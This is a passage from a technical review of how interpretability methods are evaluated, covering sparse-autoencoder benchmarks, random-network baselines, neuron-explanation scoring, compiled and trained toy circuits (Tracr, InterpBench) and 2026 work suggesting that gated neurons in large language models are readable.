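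Spurious correlation removal did much worse. It trains a probe on deliberately biased data, for example where every doctor is a man, then silences the latents most associated with gender and measures how much of the bias disappears. In the artificial version, with 10 latents silenced, the perfect autoencoder scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained ones. With 500 silenced, the correlation with true quality was −0.64, so better autoencoders tended to get worse scores. A related measure, targeted probe perturbation, had about zero correlation with true quality when 10 latents were silenced.

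Both measures also gave odd results on a real model. With 500 latents silenced, scores fell during training, which would suggest that training made the autoencoders worse.

Chanin couldn't test description scores this way, because an artificial feature such as number 1,347 has no meaning for a language model to describe. Description scores can instead be tested on a network that has learned nothing, which provides another kind of known answer.

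### Good scores from random networks

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on language models from the Pythia family and on copies with random weights. A language model wrote a description of each latent from text that activated it. It then judged from the description whether the marked words in new excerpts activated the latent.

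In the largest model, with 6.9 billion weights, the scores for the random copies overlapped with those for the trained model, even though the random copies had learned no concepts. The gap was wider in smaller models. The scores fell to roughly chance only in a control where Heap and colleagues replaced each word's input with fresh noise every time the word appeared.

The control suggests why random networks do so well. Their weights are random but fixed, so the same word produces related activations each time it occurs. A latent can then respond to one word, and a description naming that word will be correct. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. The spread increased in later layers of the trained models, where we would expect more abstract features, but stayed low in the random ones. A good description score is therefore evidence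 of what activates a latent, but not necessarily of what the model learned.

Korznikov and colleagues randomised the autoencoder instead of the model. In one version, they fixed the latents' directions at random values and trained only the rest. In another, they fixed the weights that decide what activates each latent. In a third, the directions could move during training, but only within 37 degrees of a random start. On Gemma 2, these baselines came close to fully trained autoencoders:

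| Measure | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Description score | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Sparse probing | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Half of each baseline was still trained and may make up for the random half, so the comparison doesn't prove that the trained directions are meaningless. But these scores can't be used as evidence that they are meaningful. Sparse probing can rank autoencoders roughly correctly on artificial data, yet a partly random one can still get nearly the top score on a real model. Small gaps are also hard to measure. For probes that use a single latent, Chanin found that scores from two single runs must differ by about 0.035 for the difference to be reliable.

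### Is there superposition in the neurons?

The tests so far are based on the assumption that models store features in superposition. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, accepts that something like superposition happens in the residual stream but doubts that it happens in MLP neurons. The claim is about well-trained models that are close to full capacity, since a model with spare capacity doesn't have to compress anything.

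Part of the argument is that there is far more pressure to share directions in the residual stream than in the neurons, because all 307,200 of GPT-2 XL's MLP neurons read from and write to a stream with only 1,600 entries. Linsefors also argues that superposition everywhere would create too much interference, and that correcting the errors would probably use more resources than superposition saved. The last piece of evidence comes from a new method that splits a model's weights into small working parts. It found fewer active parts in the MLP layers than there are neurons, which gives the argument some support, but only if the method finds all the parts.

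The toy models are compatible with this view. The pentagon appears in a hidden layer with no activation function, which resembles the residual stream more than it resembles MLP neurons. In the three-feature example, adding a ReLU to the hidden layer made sharing hurt performance much more. But these networks only store and retrieve features, while MLP neurons have to compute something new. Elhage and colleagues reported that a small network could compute absolute values in superposition, so they thought at least simple computation was possible.

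A later toy model, from 2025, probably does not compute in superposition, although it first looked like a clear case. It seemed to compute 100 ReLU functions with only 50 neurons. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* traces the model's advantage to unintended mixing of the inputs in the training targets. When the researchers removed the mixing, the advantage vanished.

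Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, still start from the opposite assumption, that neurons are polysemantic, and try to separate the useful connections between features from accidental ones. But they focus mainly on connections that run through the residual stream, where Linsefors also expects crowding. If Linsefors is right, sparse autoencoders may still be useful for the residual stream, but there is less reason to use them on MLP neurons.

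### One direction, four tasks

Even a perfect list of directions would be of limited use if each direction didn't have one meaning. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) tested whether directions have one meaning by steering, or adding a vector to a language model's activations to change what it writes. If directions represent concepts, a longer vector should produce more of the same concept, and the sum of two vectors should produce both concepts.

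Hewitt found counterexamples to both expectations. He trained a single vector that, at four different strengths, steered a model towards four different tasks, one of which was writing with negative sentiment. He also trained two vectors that each steered towards their own task, but whose sum steered towards an unrelated third task.

In the pentagon, features 1 and 3 add up to a weaker version of feature 2, which is unrelated to either. Adding features can therefore produce unexpected results even when every feature is a direction. Real models have far more dimensions and less overlap between any two directions, but a training procedure that searches for such a combination may well find one.

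The four strengths are harder to explain this way. In the toy model, strengthening a vector can switch an output on but never off again, because each output is a ReLU of a sum that steadily grows or shrinks. Hewitt's vector had to stop producing one task before it produced the next, so later layers, which the toy model lacks, must process the added vector in a way that depends on its length.

One objection is that these vectors are artificial, because Hewitt trained them to behave this way and a model may never produce anything similar on its own. He replies that directions from autoencoders, or from differences between average activations, are no more natural, and that trained vectors steer better. This is a fair reply about steering, but it doesn't establish how often such behaviour occurs in the activations of ordinary text. Hewitt accepts that some directions may really be linear, but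 argues that researchers shouldn't rely on this, especially for safety, and should test how well each intervention works.

Shukla, in *Behavior Is Not Representation*, tested whether breaking down a steering vector with an autoencoder turns up the latents for the concept it steers a model towards. Across 950 concepts and four steering methods, the matching latents appeared among the top 20 at most 0.4% of the time, which was not significantly better than chance. The steering vectors may work without representing the concepts. But the test also depends on the autoencoder having a correct latent for each concept, which the experiments with known features give little reason to expect.

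## Testing explanations on units and circuits whose job is known

Most scores for a description of a unit compare a list of how strongly the unit responded to each input with a list of how well each input fits the description. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) put 19 existing evaluation methods for images and text into this form. This let them test the scores by making a description worse on purpose and checking whether its score went down.

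### Activations and labels

Take a set of n inputs. The list a holds the neuron's activation on each input. The list c holds a label for each input, which is 1 if the input fits the description, 0 if it doesn't, and something in between if the labellers disagree. Some scores need the activations to be yes or no as well, so researchers count the neuron as active on, say, its top 5% of inputs. If "both" stands for the number of inputs that activate the neuron and also fit the description, four common scores are

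recall = both / inputs that activate the neuron

precision = both / inputs that fit the description

IoU = both / inputs that do either

F1 = 2 × both / (inputs that activate the neuron + inputs that fit the description)

Recall and precision mean the same here as in the audit of GPT-4's descriptions, although some papers swap the two names. F1 equals 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU), so IoU and F1 always rank descriptions in the same order. Correlation uses the activations themselves. It uses the formula that OpenAI's score for GPT-4's descriptions is based on, with the labels in place of the simulated activations.

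Evaluation methods that look very different are closely related. Showing people a neuron's top-activating examples and asking whether they fit a description measures only recall. Network Dissection uses intersection over union (IoU), and OpenAI calculated its correlations on specially selected excerpts.

Oikarinen and colleagues illustrate the differences with a neuron that responds only to pets, tested on pictures of a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The neuron is active on the first three:

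| Description | Recall | Precision | IoU | F1 | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.67 | Undefined |

Recall is perfect for "animal", because every picture that activates the neuron does show an animal. Precision is perfect for "dog" and "cat", because every dog and every cat activates it. Only IoU, F1 and correlation single out "pet". (Correlation is undefined for "animal" because all six labels are the same.)

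The annotators in the BERT experiment read only top-activating sentences, so their judgements, like recall, did not account for whether a pattern also appeared in other sentences. Oikarinen and colleagues think this contributed to the illusion, along with the choice of text collection.

### Removing labels and adding them

The pets example suggests two general tests, both of which start with a description that suits a neuron well. The missing-labels test deletes half of the description's positive labels at random, as if it had become too narrow. The extra-labels test adds positive labels to random inputs until there are twice as many, as if the description had become too broad. A useful score should fall in both tests.

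Oikarinen and colleagues ran both tests on real neurons from vision and language models and on simulated neurons that matched their concept perfectly. After rescaling every score to run from 0 to 1, they counted a fall of more than 0.001. To pass, a score had to fall for over 90% of neurons in every test. Some of the results for real neurons were:

| Score | Fell after removing labels | Fell after adding labels |
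|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7% | 0% |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% |
| Correlation on top and random inputs | 87.8% | 60.3% |
| Correlation on all inputs | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% |
| AUPRC | 95.6% | 99.5% |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% |

Only the last five of these passed, out of 18 scores, and two others were borderline. Cosine similarity is like correlation but doesn't subtract the averages first. AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, summarises how precision and recall trade off as the cut-off for a positive label changes.

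Most of the failures come from rare concepts. Suppose a neuron is active on 200 of 100,000 inputs and its labels match perfectly. Adding 200 wrong labels cuts IoU from 1 to 0.5 and correlation from 1 to 0.71. But accuracy, the share of inputs where neuron and label agree, falls only from 100% to 99.8%, because both are still zero on almost every input. For a neuron active on one input in 10,000, doubling the number of labels in the same way would lower accuracy by only a hundredth of a percentage point. This is a practical problem because sparse autoencoders are trained to have latents that are rarely active.

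Scoring on top and random inputs fails because a few random inputs rarely reveal a mistake, as with the "2000" neuron that Huang and colleagues imagined. Oikarinen and colleagues drew 25 inputs from the top 0.2% and 25 from the whole dataset. For the neuron above, the 25 random inputs have about a 5% chance of including any of the 200 wrong labels. If they include none, a description twice as broad as it should be still gets a perfect score, so the score behaves much like recall. This explains how GPT-4's descriptions could score above 0.8 and still do poorly in the audit.

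Researchers can keep the extra top inputs if they weight each input to undo the oversampling. That removes the bias, but with so few random inputs the result would still be noisy. Researchers take the shortcut mainly to reduce labeling. To measure recall, raters only have to look at the inputs that activate the neuron, while the other scores need labels for every input, including thousands unrelated to the concept.

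Generated test data have the opposite weakness. If a researcher makes 50 pictures of dogs and uses ordinary photographs as the negative examples, some of those photographs will also show dogs. Because these labels are incomplete, researchers tend to use scores that missing labels hardly affect, but those scores can't detect a description that is too narrow. Oikarinen and colleagues recommend combining precision on generated data with recall on existing data, as the audit of GPT-4's descriptions did.

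Real mistakes are not random, but the results were almost identical when the researchers broadened descriptions to real parent categories instead of adding random labels. They stress that passing is only a minimum requirement. For example, cosine similarity passes, but adding the same constant to all of a neuron's activations changes the similarity, even though the neuron still distinguishes inputs exactly as before.

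### Neurons whose concept is known

The label tests assume that the starting description is good. For some neurons we can be sure of this. An image classifier's output neuron for goldfish stands for goldfish, because training made it do so. Oikarinen and colleagues took many such neurons, scored every neuron against every concept on a list, and checked whether the correct pairs came out on top. They summarised the result as a number that is 1 if every correct pair beats every incorrect one and close to 0 for guessing:

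| Score | Average result |
|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.88 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.87 |
| AUPRC | 0.84 |
| F1 and IoU | 0.81 |
| Precision | 0.80 |
| Recall | 0.67 |
| Correlation on top and random inputs | 0.66 |

The scores that passed the label tests did best here too. Correlation lost a quarter of its value when the researchers computed it on top and random inputs. But precision did nearly as well as F1, despite badly failing the missing-labels test. This is probably because few of the wrong concepts on the list were narrower versions of the right one, so precision's main weakness rarely mattered.

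Output neurons may also differ from the neurons people most want to explain, since training pushes output neurons directly towards a named class. Oikarinen and colleagues make this point and advise against relying too much on the exact ranking. Their framework also evaluates only descriptions of what activates a unit, not descriptions of what the unit does to the output.

### Functions written in advance

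*FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) tests interpreters, meaning any systems that write descriptions, on more than 2,000 small functions with known rules. An interpreter can run a function on inputs but can't see its code. About 1,000 functions take numbers and 1,000 take text, such as one that reverses a word and then replaces a letter. Others map one thing to another, such as countries to their capitals.

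The functions most like neurons respond to words associated with a concept. The researchers told Vicuna, an open language model, to answer 1 if a word is associated with, say, road transport and 0 if not, and used

output = p₁ / (p₀ + p₁)

where p₁ and p₀ are the probabilities that Vicuna gives to the two answers. Across 140 concepts, the output averaged 0.85 for words that people had linked to the concept and 0.08 for words linked to others. A further 60 functions respond to either of two concepts, in imitation of polysemantic neurons.

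GPT-4 worked as an agent that chose its own test words. For the road transport function, it found high values for "car" and "bus" (both 0.98), a middling value for "bicycle" (0.41), a low value for "train" (0.13) and values near zero for "boat" and "helicopter". It concluded that the function responds to ground transportation vehicles, which is close but too broad, given the low value for "train". In a numerical example, the agent's readings showed a sharp drop around x = 6, but its description placed the drop between −6 and 0.

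Schwettmann and colleagues scored the interpreters' work in two ways. For numbers and strings, the interpreter wrote code, which they ran against the real function. For written descriptions, a second model saw the description and three examples, and had to pick the one that came from the real function. Guessing gives 33%. GPT-4's results were:

| Functions | Scored by | Agent | Given examples, no experiments | Agent given examples |
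|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | Code | 33% | | |
| Strings | Code | 23% | | |
| Strings | Description | 82% | | |
| Concepts | Description | 56% | 89% | 89% |
| Relations | Description | 78% | 74% | 92% |

Overall, the agent failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately. On the concept functions, it did much better when it started with ten example words, two of them related to the concept. Without these examples, agents tended to start with words like "apple", "dog" and "car", which reveal nothing about a function that responds only to arachnids.

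The two results for strings, 23% and 82%, come from the same agent and the same functions, but code has to reproduce the exact output, while a vague description may be enough to pick the right example out of three. "Transport" would usually be enough to choose "bus" over "Athena" and "GPU", so the written test is, like recall, somewhat tolerant of broad descriptions. It is also lenient about exceptions. Only two of the ten test items for the capitals function with an exception come from the exceptional region, so an interpreter that misses the exception can still get the other eight right. Small exceptions like this were what the agents missed most often. Still, Schwettmann and colleagues found their test more sensitive to small differences than asking a model to grade the description directly.

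### Compiling a program into weights

FIND's functions have inputs and outputs but no inner workings to examine. Many researchers want to explain circuits, which are sets of components and connections inside a network that together carry out a task. To test their explanations, they need a network whose inner workings are known.

*Tracr* supplies one by working backwards from a program. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, built a compiler that turns short programs into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer has attention heads, which move information between positions in a text, and MLP layers, which process each position separately. The programs are in RASP, a language with matching operations. One example computes what fraction of the letters so far are "x":

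| Letter | Is it "x"? | Fraction so far |
|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | 1 |
| a | 0 | 1/2 |
| c | 0 | 1/3 |
| x | 1 | 1/2 |

Tracr first lists the program's operations and the values each variable can take. It then uses ready-made blocks to turn the check for "x" into an MLP layer and the averaging into an attention head. Finally, it puts the blocks in order, reserves separate entries of the residual stream for each variable, and writes out the weights. The finished network's residual stream has 14 entries, of which 12 hold the input, one holds the result of the check, and one holds the fraction.

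This network has a neuron for every variable and no superposition, so it is quite unlike a trained network. Lindner and colleagues therefore trained a compression of the residual stream into fewer entries. The letter-counting network worked about as well with 6 entries as with 14. With 8, the two main variables mostly kept an entry each, the compression dropped the unneeded letters, and the markers for position shared entries, much as in the toy models of superposition.

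A second network, which sorts numbers, also kept nearly perfect accuracy after compression, but its layers' outputs had a cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the originals. The original network represented each number's place in the sorted order with a separate entry for each place. The compressed one seems to have switched to a single entry whose value gives the place. Compression made the network more realistic, but it also changed how the network solved the problem, so the program no longer described it exactly and could not serve as the known answer.

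### Training a network to keep its circuit

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) built *InterpBench*, a collection of 86 small transformers, to try to combine realistic weights with known circuits. They trained 85 of them from scratch, each to follow a Tracr network. The last follows a simplified version of a circuit that researchers had found in GPT-2. If a sentence mentions Mary and John and then has John handing something over, this circuit fills in "Mary" as the recipient.

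Training relies on interchange interventions, which swap activations between inputs. The loss has three parts:

loss = error on the task + mismatch after swaps inside the circuit + λ × error after swaps outside the circuit

The middle term penalises the new network if its output differs from the Tracr network's when the same variable is swapped in both. Earlier work did not go beyond this, so other parts of the network could take over some of the computation. The last term penalises the network if swapping an activation outside the circuit makes its answer wrong. Components outside the circuit often affected the output without this term, but had little effect once it was added. The researchers set λ between 0.4 and 10, depending on the task, and trained the 16 main networks until they passed every swap on separate validation data.

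Gupta and colleagues then ran several automatic methods for finding circuits. These methods score each connection by how likely it is to belong to the circuit. They evaluated the scores with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen connection from the true circuit scores higher than a randomly chosen one from outside it. A perfect method gets 1 and guessing gets 0.5.

ACDC removes a connection if replacing its signal hardly changes the output. It clearly beat (p ≈ 0.0004) subnetwork probing, which trains a mask to keep as few parts as possible. An earlier comparison, mostly on circuits worked out by hand, had not shown which of the two was better. Edge attribution patching did poorly. It estimates each connection's effect from gradients, which measure how much the output would change after a tiny change in the signal. A version that averages gradients over several steps did about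 as well as ACDC.

Part of this ranking may come from the training procedure. The networks had unusually small gradients, possibly because the researchers trained them until they passed every swap. Subnetwork probing and edge attribution patching both rely on gradients, so they may have ranked lower for a reason that wouldn't apply to an ordinary network.

### Scoring a circuit without knowing the answer

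For ordinary language models, researchers can't compute an AUROC, so they measure faithfulness, in the narrower sense of how little the network's output changes when they replace every signal outside the circuit. They can use known circuits to check how well faithfulness substitutes for AUROC.

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, scored circuit-finding methods on an InterpBench-style network and on ordinary language models. Some of their results for the task of completing a sentence with the right name were:

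| Method | AUROC, known circuit (higher is better) | Distance from full model, GPT-2 (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Testing each connection exactly | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| Gradient estimate, average replacements | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| Gradient estimate, replacements from other inputs | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| Averaged gradients | 0.81 | 0.03 |

Testing each connection exactly was the best method on GPT-2 but did worse than random on the known circuit. Mueller and colleagues ran it on fewer examples because it is slow, which may explain some of the difference. It also tests one connection at a time, so it can miss connections that matter only together. The two columns use different networks and different scores, so their disagreement doesn't prove that faithfulness is misleading. But a high rank on GPT-2 doesn't guarantee that a method finds the right connections.

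Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested faithfulness more directly. They took known circuits from ten InterpBench networks, swapped some of their parts for parts outside the circuit, and compared pairs of edited circuits of the same size. They counted a circuit as the better of its pair if it more often gave the full network's answer on new prompts. When they filled in the missing signals with activations from other prompts, the worse circuit got the higher faithfulness score in 0.7% to 16.3% of pairs, depending on the network. When they used zeros instead, the range rose to 8.4% to 70.2%, so on at least one network faithfulness did worse than random guessing, which would be wrong for about 50% of pairs.

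When zeros were used, edited circuits also often scored higher than the true circuit. In one network they did so in 72% of comparisons, and these higher-scoring circuits gave the full network's answer 61 percentage points less often.

Geng and colleagues attribute the errors to the replacements. The parts that remain in the circuit still receive signals from outside it, and after the replacement those signals may be unlike any they normally receive. The researchers restored some of the original signals in 100 wrongly ranked pairs, which corrected the ranking in 96. They tried up to 50 different restorations for each pair, so a single restoration is less reliable than that figure suggests.

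Their measure of the better circuit also has a limit, because matching the full network's answers on new prompts isn't enough to identify the true circuit. In all ten networks, the circuits found by the averaged-gradient method gave the full network's answer at least as often, on average, as the true circuit of the same size. Either the networks do a small part of the computation outside their official circuits, or another set of connections can preserve the answers just as well.

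### Are built networks too tidy?

One objection to all of these tests is that people designed the parts, and training may produce much messier ones. To address this, Schwettmann and colleagues added random noise to some functions, corrupted others over part of their range, and replaced some with small trained networks that only approximate them. Lindner and colleagues tried compressing their compiled networks, and they describe tests on compiled networks as a minimum bar rather than a full validation.

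Gupta and colleagues checked how realistic their InterpBench networks were. The weights in one layer had nearly the same distribution as in an ordinarily trained network, whereas most of the Tracr network's weights were zero. The researchers also ran ACDC on all three kinds of network for 11 tasks, removed the components it rejected, and compared how much accuracy fell. The InterpBench networks again resembled ordinary ones more than the Tracr networks did. However, components outside the circuit did affect the output when the researchers set activations to zero instead of swapping or averaging them. Zeroing is known to be an unreliable test, but Gupta and colleagues concede that their circuits may not be entirely correct.

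Each InterpBench network also performs only one small task, so it has too few features to need superposition. Gupta and colleagues argue that their collection is still useful as a worst-case test, because a method that can't find the circuit here won't find one in a large model. This seems too strong, since a method could fail here because of the small gradients and still work on a large model.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso checked whether their artificial data for sparse autoencoders reproduced problems already known from real language models, such as autoencoders that rebuild activations well but have poor latents. It did, which is better evidence of realism than similar-looking weights, at least for those problems.

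The most direct check is to run the same test on built and ordinary networks, as Geng and colleagues did with circuits that the automatic methods had found. When the replacements came from other prompts, faithfulness ranked the worse circuit higher in 8.7% of pairs from InterpBench and 18.0% of pairs from ordinary language models. The tasks differed, so the built networks' tidiness may not fully explain the gap, but testing on them didn't overstate the problem.

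Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, tested whole explanations in both settings. They labelled 163 components in 84 InterpBench circuits with one of five roles and a short description, based on the original programs. An agent had to work out each component's job by observing it, forming a hypothesis and testing it with an intervention. Three of the four language models they tried gave these results:

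| Model | Correct role | Quality of description (0 to 1) | Correct overall task | Correct descriptions in Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 8 of 10 |
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 6 of 10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 1 of 10 |

Always guessing the most common role would be right for 44% of components, so the role scores are less impressive than they look. As in FIND, the agents did better on the coarse test than on the detailed one.

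The last column is for a circuit that adds three numbers in an ordinary language model. Gemini, which had written the best descriptions on InterpBench, got seven of this circuit's ten components wrong. It often described a component as important because the component's activity matched the answer, although interventions showed that the component had little effect. Ten components are too few for a reliable ranking, but the result shows that a high score on built circuits doesn't guarantee good explanations of a learned one.

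Khan and colleagues had to use interventions to work out the correct roles in Llama themselves. Published explanations are an alternative, but Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) point out in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* that experts' explanations can be subjective or incomplete, and that a language model may remember them from its training data. For this reason, Khan and colleagues left out InterpBench's version of the well-known name-completion circuit.

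Researchers can also start from a hypothesis about an ordinary model. In MIB, one hypothesis is that language models add two-digit numbers by carrying the one. If a method has found the part of a model that stores the carry, copying that part's values from "30 + 47", which has no carry, into "17 + 25" should change the answer from 42 to 32. In Llama 3.1, the best method's predictions were right for 65% of such swaps in its best layer. Selected entries of the residual stream reached 58% and selected latents from a sparse autoencoder reached 55%, so the autoencoder gave no advantage. But nobody knows whether the model carries the one, so the 65% could mean that the method missed part of the carry or that the model adds in some other way.

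## The 2026 evidence that single neurons can be read

Ordinary training leaves no record of what each neuron is for, and for several years most researchers doubted that anyone could write one. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Anthropic (2023) concluded that the neuron turns out "not to be a natural unit for human understanding". The median neuron in the small language model it studied scored 0 out of 14 for readability, because the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. In 2026, several groups reported that most neurons in newer, much larger models are readable. The results changed partly because these models' neurons have a different design, and partly because researchers looked at what a neuron adds to the output as well as what activates it.

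### Neurons with a gate

Each neuron in GPT-2 computes one weighted sum. Neurons in most current language models compute two and multiply them:

g = w_gate · x

u = w_in · x

a = SiLU(g) × u

Here x is the list of numbers that the neuron reads from the residual stream, and the dot stands for a weighted sum. The function SiLU(g) = g / (1 + e⁻ᵍ) hardly changes large positive numbers and turns large negative ones into almost nothing. The first sum therefore works as a gate, because little of u gets through when g is strongly negative. Engineers call this design SwiGLU. For sums of size 3 and 2, the activation depends on the signs like this:

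| Gate (g) | Input (u) | Activation (a) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 5.72 |
| 3 | −2 | −5.72 |
| −3 | 2 | −0.28 |
| −3 | −2 | 0.28 |

With the gate open, the activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative. Researchers call these two ends the neuron's poles. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, treat each pole as a separate feature, and a little algebra shows why. When the gate is wide open, SiLU(g) is close to g, so

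a ≈ g × u = ((u + g)² − (u − g)²) / 4

The positive pole fires for inputs far along the direction w_in + w_gate, and the negative pole for inputs far along w_gate − w_in. These directions are roughly at right angles, so the poles can respond to quite different things. The neuron is two detectors that share an output, so someone who pools its largest activations regardless of sign may see two topics and wrongly call it polysemantic.

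Gerstner and Schütze (2026) separate all four combinations of signs in *GLUScope* and report that these sometimes have quite different functions. Activations with a closed gate are small, but ignoring them is not always harmless.

### What a neuron adds

After computing its activation, the neuron adds a × w_out to the residual stream. Because w_out is fixed, the neuron can only push the stream along one line, forwards at its positive pole and backwards at its negative pole. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) compared the directions that neurons read with the directions they write in 12 models. The two tended to agree in the early layers, so neurons strengthened what they detected, but tended to be opposed towards the last layers, where neurons removed some of what they detected.

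GPT-4's descriptions of GPT-2 covered only what activates a neuron, not how the neuron affects the output. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) gives an example of why this matters. A neuron in an 8-billion-weight Llama model fires on a prompt about John the Ripper, a program for cracking passwords, and on one about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it adds "John" to the output, though judged by its inputs alone it looks like a typical polysemantic neuron. The automatic description of when it fires does not mention John.

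Shone and Dunlap, who did this work in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, then asked how often a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once. This could easily happen, because w_out might be a mixture of, say, "John" and "Tuesday", both of which the neuron would add whenever it fired. They found this in about 1% or fewer of sampled cases. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most of the model.

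The 1% does not mean that 99% of neurons respond to only one thing. The John neuron passes this test even though its inputs have nothing else in common. Because the test concerns one firing at a time, a neuron could also add unrelated concepts at its two poles and still pass.

The figure also depends on the J-lens, the tool that translated outputs into words. It estimates how a change at one layer affects what the model later writes, averaged over many positions in text. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report in *Circuits Updates* that some of those positions contribute very noisy estimates that corrupt the average. If the lens missed the weaker part of a mixed output, neurons would look less mixed than they are.

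### Circuits made of neurons

Even if each neuron adds something readable, explaining an answer would be hopeless if every answer needed most of the neurons in the model. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, measured how many a simple task requires. They gave Llama 3.1 8B unfinished sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars", and took the difference between its scores for the right and wrong forms of the verb ("have" and "has"). Call this difference m. For a given set of neurons, they calculated

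faithfulness = (m with only the set active − m with nothing active) / (m of the full model − m with nothing active)

where an inactive neuron is one fixed at its average. They also calculated the same fraction with the set inactive and everything else active, and called it completeness. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. The second number guards against the problem of spare copies, since a network with a duplicate of the circuit elsewhere would still choose the right verb.

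Circuits of about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect results on both measures, counting a neuron separately at each position in the sentence. Circuits built from sparse autoencoder latents needed about as many latents. Earlier comparisons had heavily favoured autoencoders. Arora and colleagues attribute much of that advantage to the use of the MLP layer's outputs to represent neurons, since w_out has already mixed the neurons together in those outputs. Using the neurons' activations instead made the circuits about 100 times smaller, and a better method for estimating each neuron's contribution closed the remaining gap with autoencoders.

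These are short sentences built from four templates, and the measure isolates one decision. Arora and colleagues also tested something closer to reasoning, using 50 questions like "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Their method picked out 257 neurons for the Dallas question. They chose 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions and sorted them by hand into six groups, such as "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". The groups match those in an earlier study of a different model, but that is weak evidence because people who know which groups to expect will tend to find them among 257 descriptions.

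Changing the activations is a better test. Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name capitals of other states, and five of the six groups changed the model's answer in the expected way when the researchers strengthened or reversed them. Setting a single "say a capital" neuron to between zero and twice its normal activation changed the answer from the capital to the state in most of the 50 questions. Huang and colleagues had found no single neuron in GPT-2 XL that could change an answer, but their test was harder. The swapped activation had to produce a particular new answer, while here the neuron only had to switch the model from one kind of answer to another.

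### The classic examples, read again

The idea that networks pack unrelated concepts into one neuron draws heavily on a few cases in the image classifier InceptionV1. Cammarata, who helped find them, now argues that he and his colleagues misread them. One neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now thinks the neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars share.

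The other case is a circuit from 2019, where a car detector fed into several neurons for dogs. The researchers thought the network was storing the car feature across the dog neurons so that later neurons could recover it. Cammarata reports that nothing later in the network reads that combination, and he knows of no other published circuit with this structure.

He also retrained InceptionV1 with later design improvements but the same size and training data. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99–100% of those in the improved version were. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If networks combine unrelated things in one neuron when they have too few neurons, the small versions should have had more arbitrary mixtures. Instead, their neurons covered broader categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car where a larger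 network had several. This is the most persuasive part of the essay because the two explanations predict different results, though it only covers image classifiers.

From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a language model with 32 billion weights, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job and another 7% have two related jobs. He does not yet understand 2–4%. The OpenAI project he started in 2023 found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The 90% and 1.7% figures aren't comparable, because the earlier one came from scores on a simulation test and the new one from judgements about whether a pole's firings belong together.

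Those judgements leave a lot of room for interpretation. A neuron for the Titanic responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, so the number of jobs it has depends on how weak a response counts. Cammarata also describes neurons that grow offshoots during training. One first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Each step makes sense, but a chain of sensible steps can connect almost any two things. The V shape raises the same doubt because that explanation, like the proper names in neuron 221's sentences, came after the fact. It would be easy to test with pictures of other V-shaped objects. To test the 90% figure, readers could judge pairs of topics without knowing whether each pair came from one neuron or two. If they found a connection nearly as often in the pairs from two neurons, the figure would mean little.

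Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns against relying too heavily on the number. In the same news summary, Chris Potts of Stanford calls the essay little more than a hunch, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind calls it interesting but not a significant change to the big picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center objects that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models.

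### Cutting the weakest activations

The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. In such a model, a router sends each token to only a few groups of neurons, called experts. For every token in every layer, the researchers kept the 320 strongest activations among the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and set the other 92.2% to zero. The model's loss rose by only 2.9%.

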